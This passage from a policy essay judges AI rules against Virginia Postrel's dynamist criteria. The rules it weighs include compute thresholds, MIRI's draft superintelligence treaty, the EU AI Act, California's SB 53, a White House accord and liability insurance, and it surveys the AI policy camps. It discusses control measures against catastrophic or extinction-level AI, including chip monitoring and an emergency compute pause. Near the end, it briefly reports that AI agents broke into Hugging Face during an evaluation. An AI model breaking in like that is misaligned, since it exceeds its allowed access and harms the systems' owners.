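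Aguirre expects a large and varied industry under his proposed limits. If companies couldn't keep making models bigger, they would make smaller ones better and more specialized, and he thinks there would probably be more room for start-ups. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he sees "an enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing", because he believes people can build AGI later if it proves safe, and almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards.

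About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year wait would exclude roughly 7 percent of those now alive, though AGI would not have saved most of them. "Almost everyone" is therefore fair for a short wait but becomes less accurate as the wait gets longer. The argument also depends on somebody knowing when it was safe to end the wait, and then ending it.

He and Toner disagree most directly about open models. Users can usually remove the safeguards once a model is public, so Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what developers may publish, like those on the details of nuclear weapons. He acknowledges an "acute tension" between decentralization and safety, but doubts that open models would do much to spread power, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. The example is weaker than it looks, because Google built Android on Linux, which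 anyone may copy and modify, and Linux also runs most web servers. Toner's objection about falling costs applies here too, since restrictions on publishing one company's model do little once many others can afford to build its equal.

Aguirre worries about concentrated power, and thinks AGI would be the worst source of it, because whoever controlled it would no longer need other people. With the gates to AGI closed, he would have public bodies and nonprofits develop AI, make companies pay the people whose data they use, and give everyone an AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user first. A dynamist could share his aim of keeping people in charge, and even accept closing the gates, but prefer that many competing companies offer the assistants. Someone would still have to decide when a tool had become too autonomous, general and capable. Aguirre wants enormous care well before a system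 reaches that point, and the earlier that care begins, the larger the number of ordinary experiments that will need permission.

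## Can a fixed limit on dangerous AI be a dynamist rule?

Aguirre's cap on computing power is a fixed limit, or what lawyers call a bright-line rule. Such a rule forbids a defined act outright instead of weighing each case. Officials who issue licences have to judge whether each project is safe enough, while officials who enforce a fixed limit only have to find out whether somebody crossed it. A dynamist who dislikes licensing boards might therefore accept a fixed limit if its meaning stayed the same over time, which is hard to achieve with limits on AI.

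### The case for a line

Postrel's chapter on rules contains a good example of strict rules that left people free. In Reason, she cites the urban scholar Anne Vernez Moudon on San Francisco at the turn of the twentieth century. The city laid out uniform blocks with small, regular lots and applied strict but general legal rules. Within those rules, owners built detached houses and rows, tried different façades, opened shops on the ground floor, and came to put commercial buildings on corners. The Victorian blocks have since adapted to a century of new technologies and new kinds of residents.

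A limit on AI could work similarly. If the law forbids training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer can tell in advance whether its plan is legal, without describing it to a board and waiting for an answer. Officials have to make one difficult judgement when they set the limit, but they don't have to predict what each new system will do.

Postrel objects to "specific rules enforced with broad discretion (and hence uncertainty)", and the federal government's review of frontier models shows why. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June order asked for a month's access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Three months later the government still had not published its framework for these reviews, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter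 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release it. Although the framework is voluntary, a start-up could not look up what the reviewers would check.

A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute than vaguer wording. International agreements often use numerical caps for this reason, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

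It is less clear whether such a cap is general. Dickinson quotes Hayek's requirement that rules be "independent of purpose" and apply to an unknown number of people. A cap on computing power easily meets the first half, since it applies equally to a poetry model and a weapons model. But only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so legislators who set a very high cap know roughly whom they are regulating.

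### The measure changes its meaning

People fear what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit that directly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability. They therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

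Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also set thresholds in operations, at 10^25 and 10^26 respectively. Developers may cross these thresholds, but they take on extra duties when they do.

The Montreal Protocol had a more stable unit, since a tonne of CFC-11 did as much damage to ozone in 1996 as in 1987. A training operation achieves more every year because researchers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the number would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, so a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^24.

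| Years passed | Operations needed for what first took 10^26 | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the treaty's 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | No | No |

A developer who matched the original model after a year would already use well under California's threshold. The exact dates depend on the estimate of how fast the requirement falls. If it only halved each year, the model would still need 1.25 × 10^25 operations after three years, just above the EU's threshold. If it fell fivefold each year, the model would need 8 × 10^23 by then, which is below the treaty's ban as well.

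Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress.

Lawmakers can leave the compute limit unchanged, which would permit more capable models every year, or lower it to keep the permitted capability constant. Lowering it would mean cutting the treaty's 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 after three years, and the prohibition would reach ever smaller developers. Either way, the limit is a rough guide to danger because some developers use compute more efficiently than others. It could miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently or catch a harmless one that wasn't.

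Counting training operations also leaves out the computing power a model uses after training. Some newer models give better answers when they use more computing power to work on a question. Scher and colleagues admit that this trend could weaken their plan, which relies on capable AI needing very large training runs.

### What it takes to hold the line

Suppose a model needs slightly more than 10^24 operations, so the treaty prohibits it. A little over four years later, at the same threefold rate, someone could match it with 10^22 operations and would need no approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do that much training in about a week. Together, those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a small company.

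To stop this, the draft treaty would also restrict research. The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered computers, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Member countries could not support prohibited research, even by teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think the limit would fail without these restrictions. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't want governments to monitor those.

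This is good evidence for the complaint that limits spread. A dynamist might accept a ban on a few enormous training runs, but would be much less willing to accept a body that decides which ideas people may investigate. Wider limits also require watching more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, while about a million people work for the main hardware firms. Their proposed checks include interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work.

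The monitoring of chips would be much narrower than Bostrom's freedom tags. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and that American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. An open society can evidently tolerate constant inspection of a few kinds of building. These precedents are less reassuring about monitoring researchers, since a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

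Not every ban spreads this way. An international protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons designed specifically to blind people permanently. Scher and colleagues note that it doesn't try to prevent every test or accidental creation of such a weapon. Governments can leave those gaps because one illegal laser would be terrible for its victims but would not end civilization. MIRI's researchers believe that one superintelligence could, so they would prohibit activities well short of building one. How far a limit spreads seems to depend largely on how many violations its drafters can tolerate.

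### Four instruments and five criteria

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) came before MIRI's draft treaty, when few people had drafted anything concrete, and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's draft is a better test of the idea because it specifies who would approve training runs, who could change the thresholds, and what would happen to a country that left.

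The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold of 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with models above 10^26 operations and annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. SB 53 combines a computing threshold with a disclosure law, so its duties appear under disclosure in the table below.

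New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on safety disclosures and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 is an audit and disclosure measure. In California, two proposals deal with oversight bodies and auditors. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have the state recognise private bodies that certify developers.

The newest instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company is expected to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

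| Postrel's criterion | Superintelligence treaty | Computing threshold | Audit and disclosure laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can act on their own knowledge | Poor: small projects are free, but much research is not | Good: developers choose their own methods | Good: no permission needed, and outsiders learn more | Good: each company designs its own controls |
| Rules apply to generic units | Mixed: operations are generic, "advance toward ASI" is not | Mixed: one number for all, but its meaning drifts | Mixed: the same duties for all large developers, but someone must define "large" | Poor: each company decides what "robust" controls are |
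| Commitments are clear and enforceable | Mixed: no end date, but officials can move the thresholds | Good: a clear number with legal duties attached | Good: a state can penalize broken promises | Poor: no legal force |
| Criticism, competition and feedback | Poor: it protects whistleblowers but forbids many of the experiments that could prove it wrong | Mixed: it spares small rivals but misses efficient models | Good, if auditors are independent | Mixed: auditors report to the company's own board |
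| People can nest specific rules inside | Poor: one limit worldwide, with force as a last resort | Good: places can set different thresholds | Good: states and auditors can try different methods | Mixed: companies write standards together, and others can stay out |

The treaty's poor scores come less from the ban itself than from the rules around it. Above 10^22 operations, a developer would have to hand over its code, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This is again case-by-case permission, and it applies from 10^22 operations up to 100 times that amount. A country that left the treaty would still have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, and other governments could still take military action if it later tried to build superintelligence.

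The audit and disclosure laws score best, but a rule that forbids very little can more easily leave society open. The table doesn't measure how well each rule protects people. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the treaty is the only one of the four that would stop companies from building it, and a society that chose the top-scoring laws instead might not survive.

### Can anyone enforce the accord?

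Hindustan Times reports that the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that companies will run "robust internal controls" and arrange independent assessments of whether those are "operating as intended", but the companies themselves decide what the controls are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord specifies neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

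Suppose a signatory is about to lose a race to release a model and skips the outside assessment. The government could not fine it for breaking the accord. Customers might never find out, because none of the four layers requires the company to publish its auditor's findings. A board committee could object, but its members would be judging a delay that might cost their own company a lot of money. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes treated broken privacy promises as deception and might try the same here, but it would have to show that the company had broken a promise this vague.

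California's SB 53 could do more, because it obliges large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company wrote the accord's four layers into its SB 53 framework and then violated them, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law's full duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one such fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a company's annual revenue. That is a weak deterrent, though the lawsuit would make the breach public.

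This route depends on the states keeping their laws. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, describes a March proposal for federal law to override state AI laws. A single national rule would be more predictable for developers, which counts in its favour on the commitments criterion. But overriding state laws before Congress has agreed on an enforceable rule would leave people with a voluntary promise instead of laws they could compare.

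The accord could still lead to firmer rules. It raises the possibility of turning its steps into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A dynamist might welcome standards that engineers have tried in practice before legislators adopt them. The danger is that six rich companies write requirements that their smaller competitors can't afford.

### Disclosure, and who can use it

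Toner matched several policies to Postrel's criteria, including transparency, whistleblower protection and outside audits. She calls transparency "everyone's favorite consensus recommendation" and thinks that both it and whistleblower protection help companies make commitments. She thinks a system of outside auditors could even count as nested rules.

Postrel had something similar in mind in 1998. In Reason, she quotes the technology writer Esther Dyson, who wanted providers on the internet to label themselves honestly and then "do what they promise to do", so that users could choose the rules that suited them. SB 53 is quite close to this, since it makes a developer publish a safety plan and keep to it, but lets the developer, not the state, write the plan.

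Dyson's users could leave a website whose label they disliked, but people who have never used a company's AI can't avoid the effects if it helps a stranger make a weapon, so publishing the risk gives them little choice. Disclosure works better when someone, such as a government, a court or a business customer that refuses to buy, can act on it before the harm occurs. It also gives people an alternative to trusting a company's public statements, which was previously their main option.

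Another weakness of audits is that the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a more lenient one the next year. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid agencies to rate those securities, and the agencies gave excellent ratings to many that later failed. Competition among auditors helps only if they compete to find faults. AB 1405's register would at least give people somewhere to complain about a bad auditor. Auditors also need enough access to the model, as the hidden-objective experiment by Marks and colleagues suggested.

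### Making somebody pay

Liability needs no threshold, so it can't go out of date the way a computing limit does. Dickinson prefers general laws about harm, contracts and crime for this reason. If a model causes damage through someone's carelessness, a court doesn't need to know whether training it took 10^24 or 10^26 operations. He also cites the legal scholar Anat Lior, who proposed private insurance as an alternative to regulation in some contexts.

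Compulsory insurance could deal with developers who risk more damage than they could pay for. For example, a law might require developers to insure against $10 billion of damage to others. If an insurer put the yearly chance of such a loss at 1 in 1,000, the expected cost would be $10 million a year, and the premium would be somewhat higher. A developer that convinced the insurer that its own chance was 1 in 10,000 could save about $9 million a year. Compulsory insurance fits Postrel's criteria better than almost any official safety standard because developers could choose any safety method that worked, and insurers that misjudged the risk would lose their own money.

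That 1 in 1,000 is hard to estimate because insurers rely heavily on past claims, and there are none for the worst AI accidents. The nuclear industry had the same problem. Since 1957 American law has limited what the industry must pay after an accident, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst case. Operators must carry insurance, but the limit protects them from some of the consequences of failure, and Postrel's criteria rule out such protection. An early version of SB 813 could have had a similar effect by helping certified developers defend themselves against some lawsuits.

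Courts and insurers are no use in a disaster that kills everyone. Liability therefore can't replace the kind of limit MIRI wants, though it can replace limits on many ordinary uses of AI.

### Drawing a better line

The most dynamist limits forbid an act whose meaning doesn't change as AI improves. Scher and colleagues mention a 2024 agreement between the United States and China that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. Handing a launch decision to a machine is the same act however capable the machine is. A limit on it would affect a few governments and no civilian experiments. Such a limit is hard to verify and would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, but it is good evidence that a strict rule about AI need not restrict much beyond the act it forbids.

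Where lawmakers must rely on computing power, they can use a threshold to decide which developers to examine more closely. The EU's AI Act does roughly this. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can place a smaller model in the same category if its abilities justify it. The Commission can also update the threshold. This flexibility corrects both errors of a plain threshold but makes the law somewhat less predictable, because the more often officials make exceptions, the less a developer can infer from the threshold.

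Expiry dates are more contentious. The draft treaty has no end date, but a conference would review it every three years. Its governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could block a proposal to loosen the rules. If the treaty had an expiry date, either could end it by refusing to renew it. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be fatal will want a deadlock to preserve the ban, while someone who fears a permanent authority will want a deadlock to end the ban.

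One compromise would keep the ban on the largest training runs but make the restrictions on research expire unless governments renewed them. By the earlier calculation, if the restrictions lapsed, research would take about four years to shrink the training run needed for a model just over the prohibited limit to a size allowed without approval. That would give governments time to restore restrictions they had let lapse by mistake. But a single discovery as big as the transformer would use up almost half of that time, so governments would have to notice it quickly. Restoring the restrictions also would not erase what researchers had already learned.

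How easily officials can tighten a limit also matters. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. That is a sensible use of an expiry date. The conditions for ending the whole agreement are vaguer. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until, among other things, alignment research has a record of success over several years. A dynamist would want the agreement to spell out more of the details from the start, including who decides what counts as success, because an authority that defines the conditions later can keep adding to them.

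People who think officials have misapplied a limit also need a way to appeal. The draft lets researchers ask the division that classifies research to clarify or change a boundary, but only governments can use its formal dispute procedure. An independent panel with short deadlines and published reasons would serve researchers better, and later applicants could learn from its decisions where the boundary lies. The panel should decide only whether a project crosses the boundary, because it would become a licensing board if it could also excuse projects that seemed worthwhile.

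## Where do the AI camps fall?

People who argue about rules for AI usually belong to a camp with its own manifesto or founding essay. Postrel's axis classifies people by whether they want change and whether they think an authority should direct it, which produced the four positions in the earlier table. In debates about AI, people also disagree about what counts as failure. Someone who fears stagnation and someone who fears extinction can agree about central planning and still disagree about whether to limit AI training.

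### Safety advocates

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two months earlier, Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter asking such companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months.

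Safety advocates largely agree that failure means irreversibly losing control of AI, but they agree much less about who should direct the technology. MIRI wants governments to forbid superintelligence, Toner wants time for thousands of organizations to prepare, and the company heads want to build it carefully themselves.

Supporters of a halt look the most stasist, but that depends on what they want the time for. One reader of the LessWrong essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* thought it wrongly assumed that the aim was to build better institutions. Most people the reader had heard talk about buying time wanted it for technical work on alignment, which accumulates even when it goes slowly. The reader doubted that a hundred years of such work would be enough, and had come to put much more weight on making people more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded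 MIRI, has also suggested this, and it is a goal few reactionaries have shared.

These supporters of a halt want a great deal of change, but they want an authority to block one route to it. In the earlier table, they would be closer to Klein than to Buchanan, though Klein wants the state to build things and they mainly want it to stop one thing from being built.

### Accelerationists and the red flag

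Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Much of it could have come from Postrel. Andreessen cites Hayek on knowledge, praises markets for discovering what no planner could, and includes Postrel in a closing list of "patron saints". He also counts "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society. This groups safety advocates with AI ethicists, although many of them strongly dislike each other.

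Andreessen differs from Postrel on pace. A dynamist lets people's choices decide how fast a technology spreads, and accepts that customers may not want it. Andreessen calls for deliberate acceleration and writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". In interviews he has compared resistance to AI to the British laws that once required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle.

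John Q (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, answers him with the history of British roads. Parliament wrote the red flag laws for steam traction engines, which might frighten horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz had built a petrol car. Drivers largely ignored the speed limits that followed, and Britain abolished them in 1931. In 1934, when barely a tenth of households owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists. The next year Parliament set a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, and the police enforced it. Deaths fell by more than 10 percent in the first year.

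Britain also introduced compulsory driving tests in 1935, so we can't give the speed limit all the credit. A speed limit also slows cars without necessarily slowing the car industry, while Andreessen is talking about the pace of invention. But his red flag comparison has the same weakness, and the history of the speed limit makes the word "any" hard to defend. The 30-mile limit was also a good dynamist rule, since it applied to vehicles generally and left people free to choose where to drive.

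Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is less like Postrel's outlook. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Beff Jezos. In 2022 he and his co-author claimed that thermodynamics favours ever larger and more intelligent civilizations, and advised people to go along with it. Verdon thinks physics has already given the future a direction, which conflicts with Postrel's view that nobody can predict it.

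Accelerationists also disagree about whether people need to stay in charge. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for his firm a16z, Andreessen reassured readers that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people". If AI systems displaced humanity and flourished, he would have been wrong about AI, but e/acc's founders might count it as a success because they have no special allegiance to biological intelligence.

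The economist Robin Hanson gives a calmer version of this view in *AI is Acceleration*. He argues that most objections to AI are objections to the future, which AI might only bring sooner. He says descendants have always become more capable than their living ancestors, developed different values, and eventually won most conflicts with them. If machines replace nearly all labour, he expects wages to fall below what humans can live on, and he thinks people should insure against losing their jobs suddenly.

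If Hanson is right, Postrel's axis should sort people into AI camps quite well, because their attitude to AI would follow from their attitude to change. His argument fits complaints about strange art or lost jobs. It fits less well with Manheim's fear that change will outrun people's ability to adapt. Hanson mentions the timing of change as an exception, but Manheim considers it most of the problem.

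### American Dynamism

Andreessen Horowitz also invests under the label "American dynamism", which Postrel distinguishes from her own term. She told Kabaservice that it belongs to "the Palantir part of the world", a reference to the company that sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and police. She was fairly sympathetic to it. National security and law enforcement are essential services, she said, and the government could buy what they need with less paperwork and fewer cost-plus contracts, which cover a supplier's expenses and add a profit. She had recently heard Bobby Ray Inman, a former senior intelligence official, contrast the military he joined in the 1950s with his later years in government, when people were so anxious to avoid mistakes that nobody could make a decision.

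These investors are dynamists about how companies supply the state, but less so about what the state should seek. Many start-ups can compete to build a drone, but the Pentagon decides whether to buy drones. People whom the police watch with a new program can't switch to a competitor, so the program may get better for the police without getting any better for the people being watched.

They also think of failure in national terms. *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), a conversation between Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen published by a16z, has an editors' introduction that says a better economy and a safer world are possible only if America leads. In his earlier essay, Andreessen wanted companies, scientists and governments to work together until Western AI dominated the world. By that standard, a better Chinese model would be a defeat even if customers freely chose it. Postrel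 feels closer to the people who run *Works in Progress*, a mostly British magazine where she is an editor.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to Andreessen in the November 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He agreed that delaying useful technology costs lives, but put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent. His alternative, d/acc, is to speed up some technologies ahead of others. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", though he also uses it for "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential".

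Buterin observes that mountains helped Switzerland govern itself because they made it easier to defend than to attack, and he wants technology to do the same elsewhere. Cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines would make a pandemic harder to start, and better-checked software would be harder to break into. He likes Community Notes as a defense against misinformation. This feature of the social network X adds a correction to a post only if users who normally disagree rate the correction helpful, so no official has to decide what is true.

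Toner couldn't easily match defensive technology to Postrel's five criteria. It seems to support an assumption behind them, that the damage from other people's mistakes and attacks stays small. A good defence limits that damage without requiring anybody to ask permission.

In 2023 Buterin relied mostly on persuading builders and donors. In January 2025 he added two measures in case persuasion was too slow. The first would make people who use, deploy or develop AI liable for the harm it does. If liability proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Under this scheme, industrial AI chips would work only if three international bodies signed an authorization every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one company's chips and not another's.

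The pause is extremely centralized, but it gives officials almost no discretion over individual companies, and Postrel considers such discretion one of the worst features of technocratic rules. An obvious weakness is that any one of the three bodies could threaten to stop the whole industry unless it got some unrelated concession. Buterin offers the pause only as a last resort, and a supporter of d/acc can reject it and keep everything else.

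### Critics of present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, first became widely known for finding faults in products already on sale. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Within seven months, all three companies had released versions that made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. Outsiders had led three large companies to correct their products, which is very close to what Postrel means by criticism and feedback.

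In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions). They connect these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that safety advocates and accelerationists want much the same utopia.

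An idea's ancestry is weak evidence against it, because a warning may be correct whoever first gave it. Gebru and Torres have a better argument from engineering. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but a system that is supposed to do everything can't be properly tested because nobody can write a specification for it. They want developers to build systems for defined tasks instead. This is quite close to Aguirre's Tool AI, although his institute belongs to the movement they attack. A dynamist could object that the internet wouldn't have met this standard either, since its designers didn't know what people would use it for.

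Other critics worry more about who controls AI. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* describes the original Luddites as skilled workers who feared that a few owners, backed by the state, would dictate the terms of change. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) discusses what that history means for AI. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, sees bosses using it as leverage to deskill and destabilize their workers. The history gives this reading some support, since the Luddites in Nottinghamshire often spared machines whose owners paid the customary rates.

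Some of these critics use Postrel's vocabulary against the industry. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, an interview with Hedges, the historian Jill Lepore connects Silicon Valley's leaders to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers to run society. She wants public oversight of what those leaders build. Paul Nemitz, who led the European Commission's work on the GDPR, co-wrote *The Open Future and Its Enemies*, whose title is almost the same as Postrel's. *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Nemitz and his co-authors blame three decades of too little regulation for today's concentrations of wealth and power, and they propose more law as the remedy.

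### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a better model changes little until people build products with it and organizations rearrange their work around those products.

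Several of their reasons resemble Postrel's. Much of what an organization knows is tacit, so each industry has to experiment for itself. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, when factory owners had redesigned their buildings and jobs to suit them. Mistakes slow adoption too. A program from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then someone had usually noticed the problem.

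Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are old, and AI has improved a great deal since, but they still illustrate why the number of people who have tried a technology can exaggerate how much it has changed their work.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience, in much the same sense as Wildavsky, over nonproliferation as protection against catastrophe. A model that writes a polite email can't tell whether the sender is a fraudster, so they would rather improve the recipient's email filter. They also favour open models and competition among regulators. They still support regulation, writing that society "can and must regulate" new high-stakes uses. Their example is the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after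 automated trading contributed to a stock-market crash in 2010.

"AI as Normal Technology" relies heavily on its forecast, which it presents as a median outcome and not a certainty. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, but concedes that open models and more competition could make a superintelligence harder to control if one arrived. It also predicts that the risks will come mostly from deploying AI, not from developing it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against this prediction, because the agents broke in during an evaluation.

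### What Postrel has said about AI

Postrel's recent remarks are closest to the normal-technology view. In August 2026 she told Lindsey (2026), in *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*, that AI's effects on work would be slow and complicated. She expected some people to move from office jobs to work that needs their physical presence, and thought there would be winners and losers, but that the gains would not all go to one group.

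Lindsey feared that AI would mostly help people at the top while many others came to depend on it. Postrel replied that at a conference on AI and music, a Grammy-winning producer had said people at Princeton were worried about the new tools while musicians outside such places were embracing them. She added that her nephew uses AI a lot to run his furniture and contracting business. Two anecdotes can't settle who will gain, but they show how Postrel tends to look first at who is trying a new thing and what they do with it.

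She thinks one reason for American pessimism about AI is that journalists have watched the internet destroy jobs in their own trade for at least 25 years. If AI had arrived around 1968, Americans would have seen it after two decades of rapid growth, which is roughly how she explains China's more cheerful attitude now. This may well explain some of the mood, but it doesn't show that the pessimism is wrong.

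Postrel is less sympathetic to the Luddites than Merchant is. She told Lindsey that they just didn't want to lose their jobs and were not idealists, and that they had benefited from earlier spinning machines. Both accounts can be true, since a worker may fear for his wages and also resent the employer who sets them.

Postrel's conversation with Lindsey was about work, education and culture, and didn't cover extinction or rules for frontier AI. She has also hosted Dean Ball (podcast listing, *Dean Ball on AI regulation*). Ball had attacked SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Hosting a critic of one bill doesn't show what Postrel thinks about limits on superintelligence.

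### A statement with signatures from left and right

If Postrel's 1990 prediction still holds, AI should unite people on the left and right who dislike open-ended change. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, seems at first to fit that prediction. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

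But Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, and Richard Branson, who started a spaceflight company, also signed. If a shared stasist outlook had brought the signatories together, they should agree more about trade and borders than Branson, who campaigned against Brexit, and Bannon, who welcomed it. A simpler explanation is that people of every political outlook want to survive, and a petition against nuclear war could attract an equally odd list.

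The two conditions for lifting the ban also differ. Researchers could meet the demand for scientific consensus by producing evidence, which puts learning first, as Postrel does. The demand for public support is more stasist, since a majority could refuse just because it disliked the idea. The statement doesn't specify who decides when either condition has been met. Russell, who signed it, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense. Bannon could sign the same statement while hoping that superintelligence is never built.

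### Ninety-nine votes to one

The other test is a US Senate vote. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied this moratorium to federal money for broadband. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Fewer senators opposed the idea than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the Senate effort for the moratorium, also voted to remove it. Two days earlier he had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn then decided the exemptions were too weak and withdrew her support. Once the provision was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted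 to keep it.

People who fought the moratorium while it could still have passed are better evidence. They included Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley on the right and Senator Ed Markey on the left, along with 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors. All of them could have had reasons unrelated to the future of technology. The governors were defending their states' power to make laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill, said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and objected that the provision violated states' rights. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, so Blackburn had local interests to defend in addition to protecting children.

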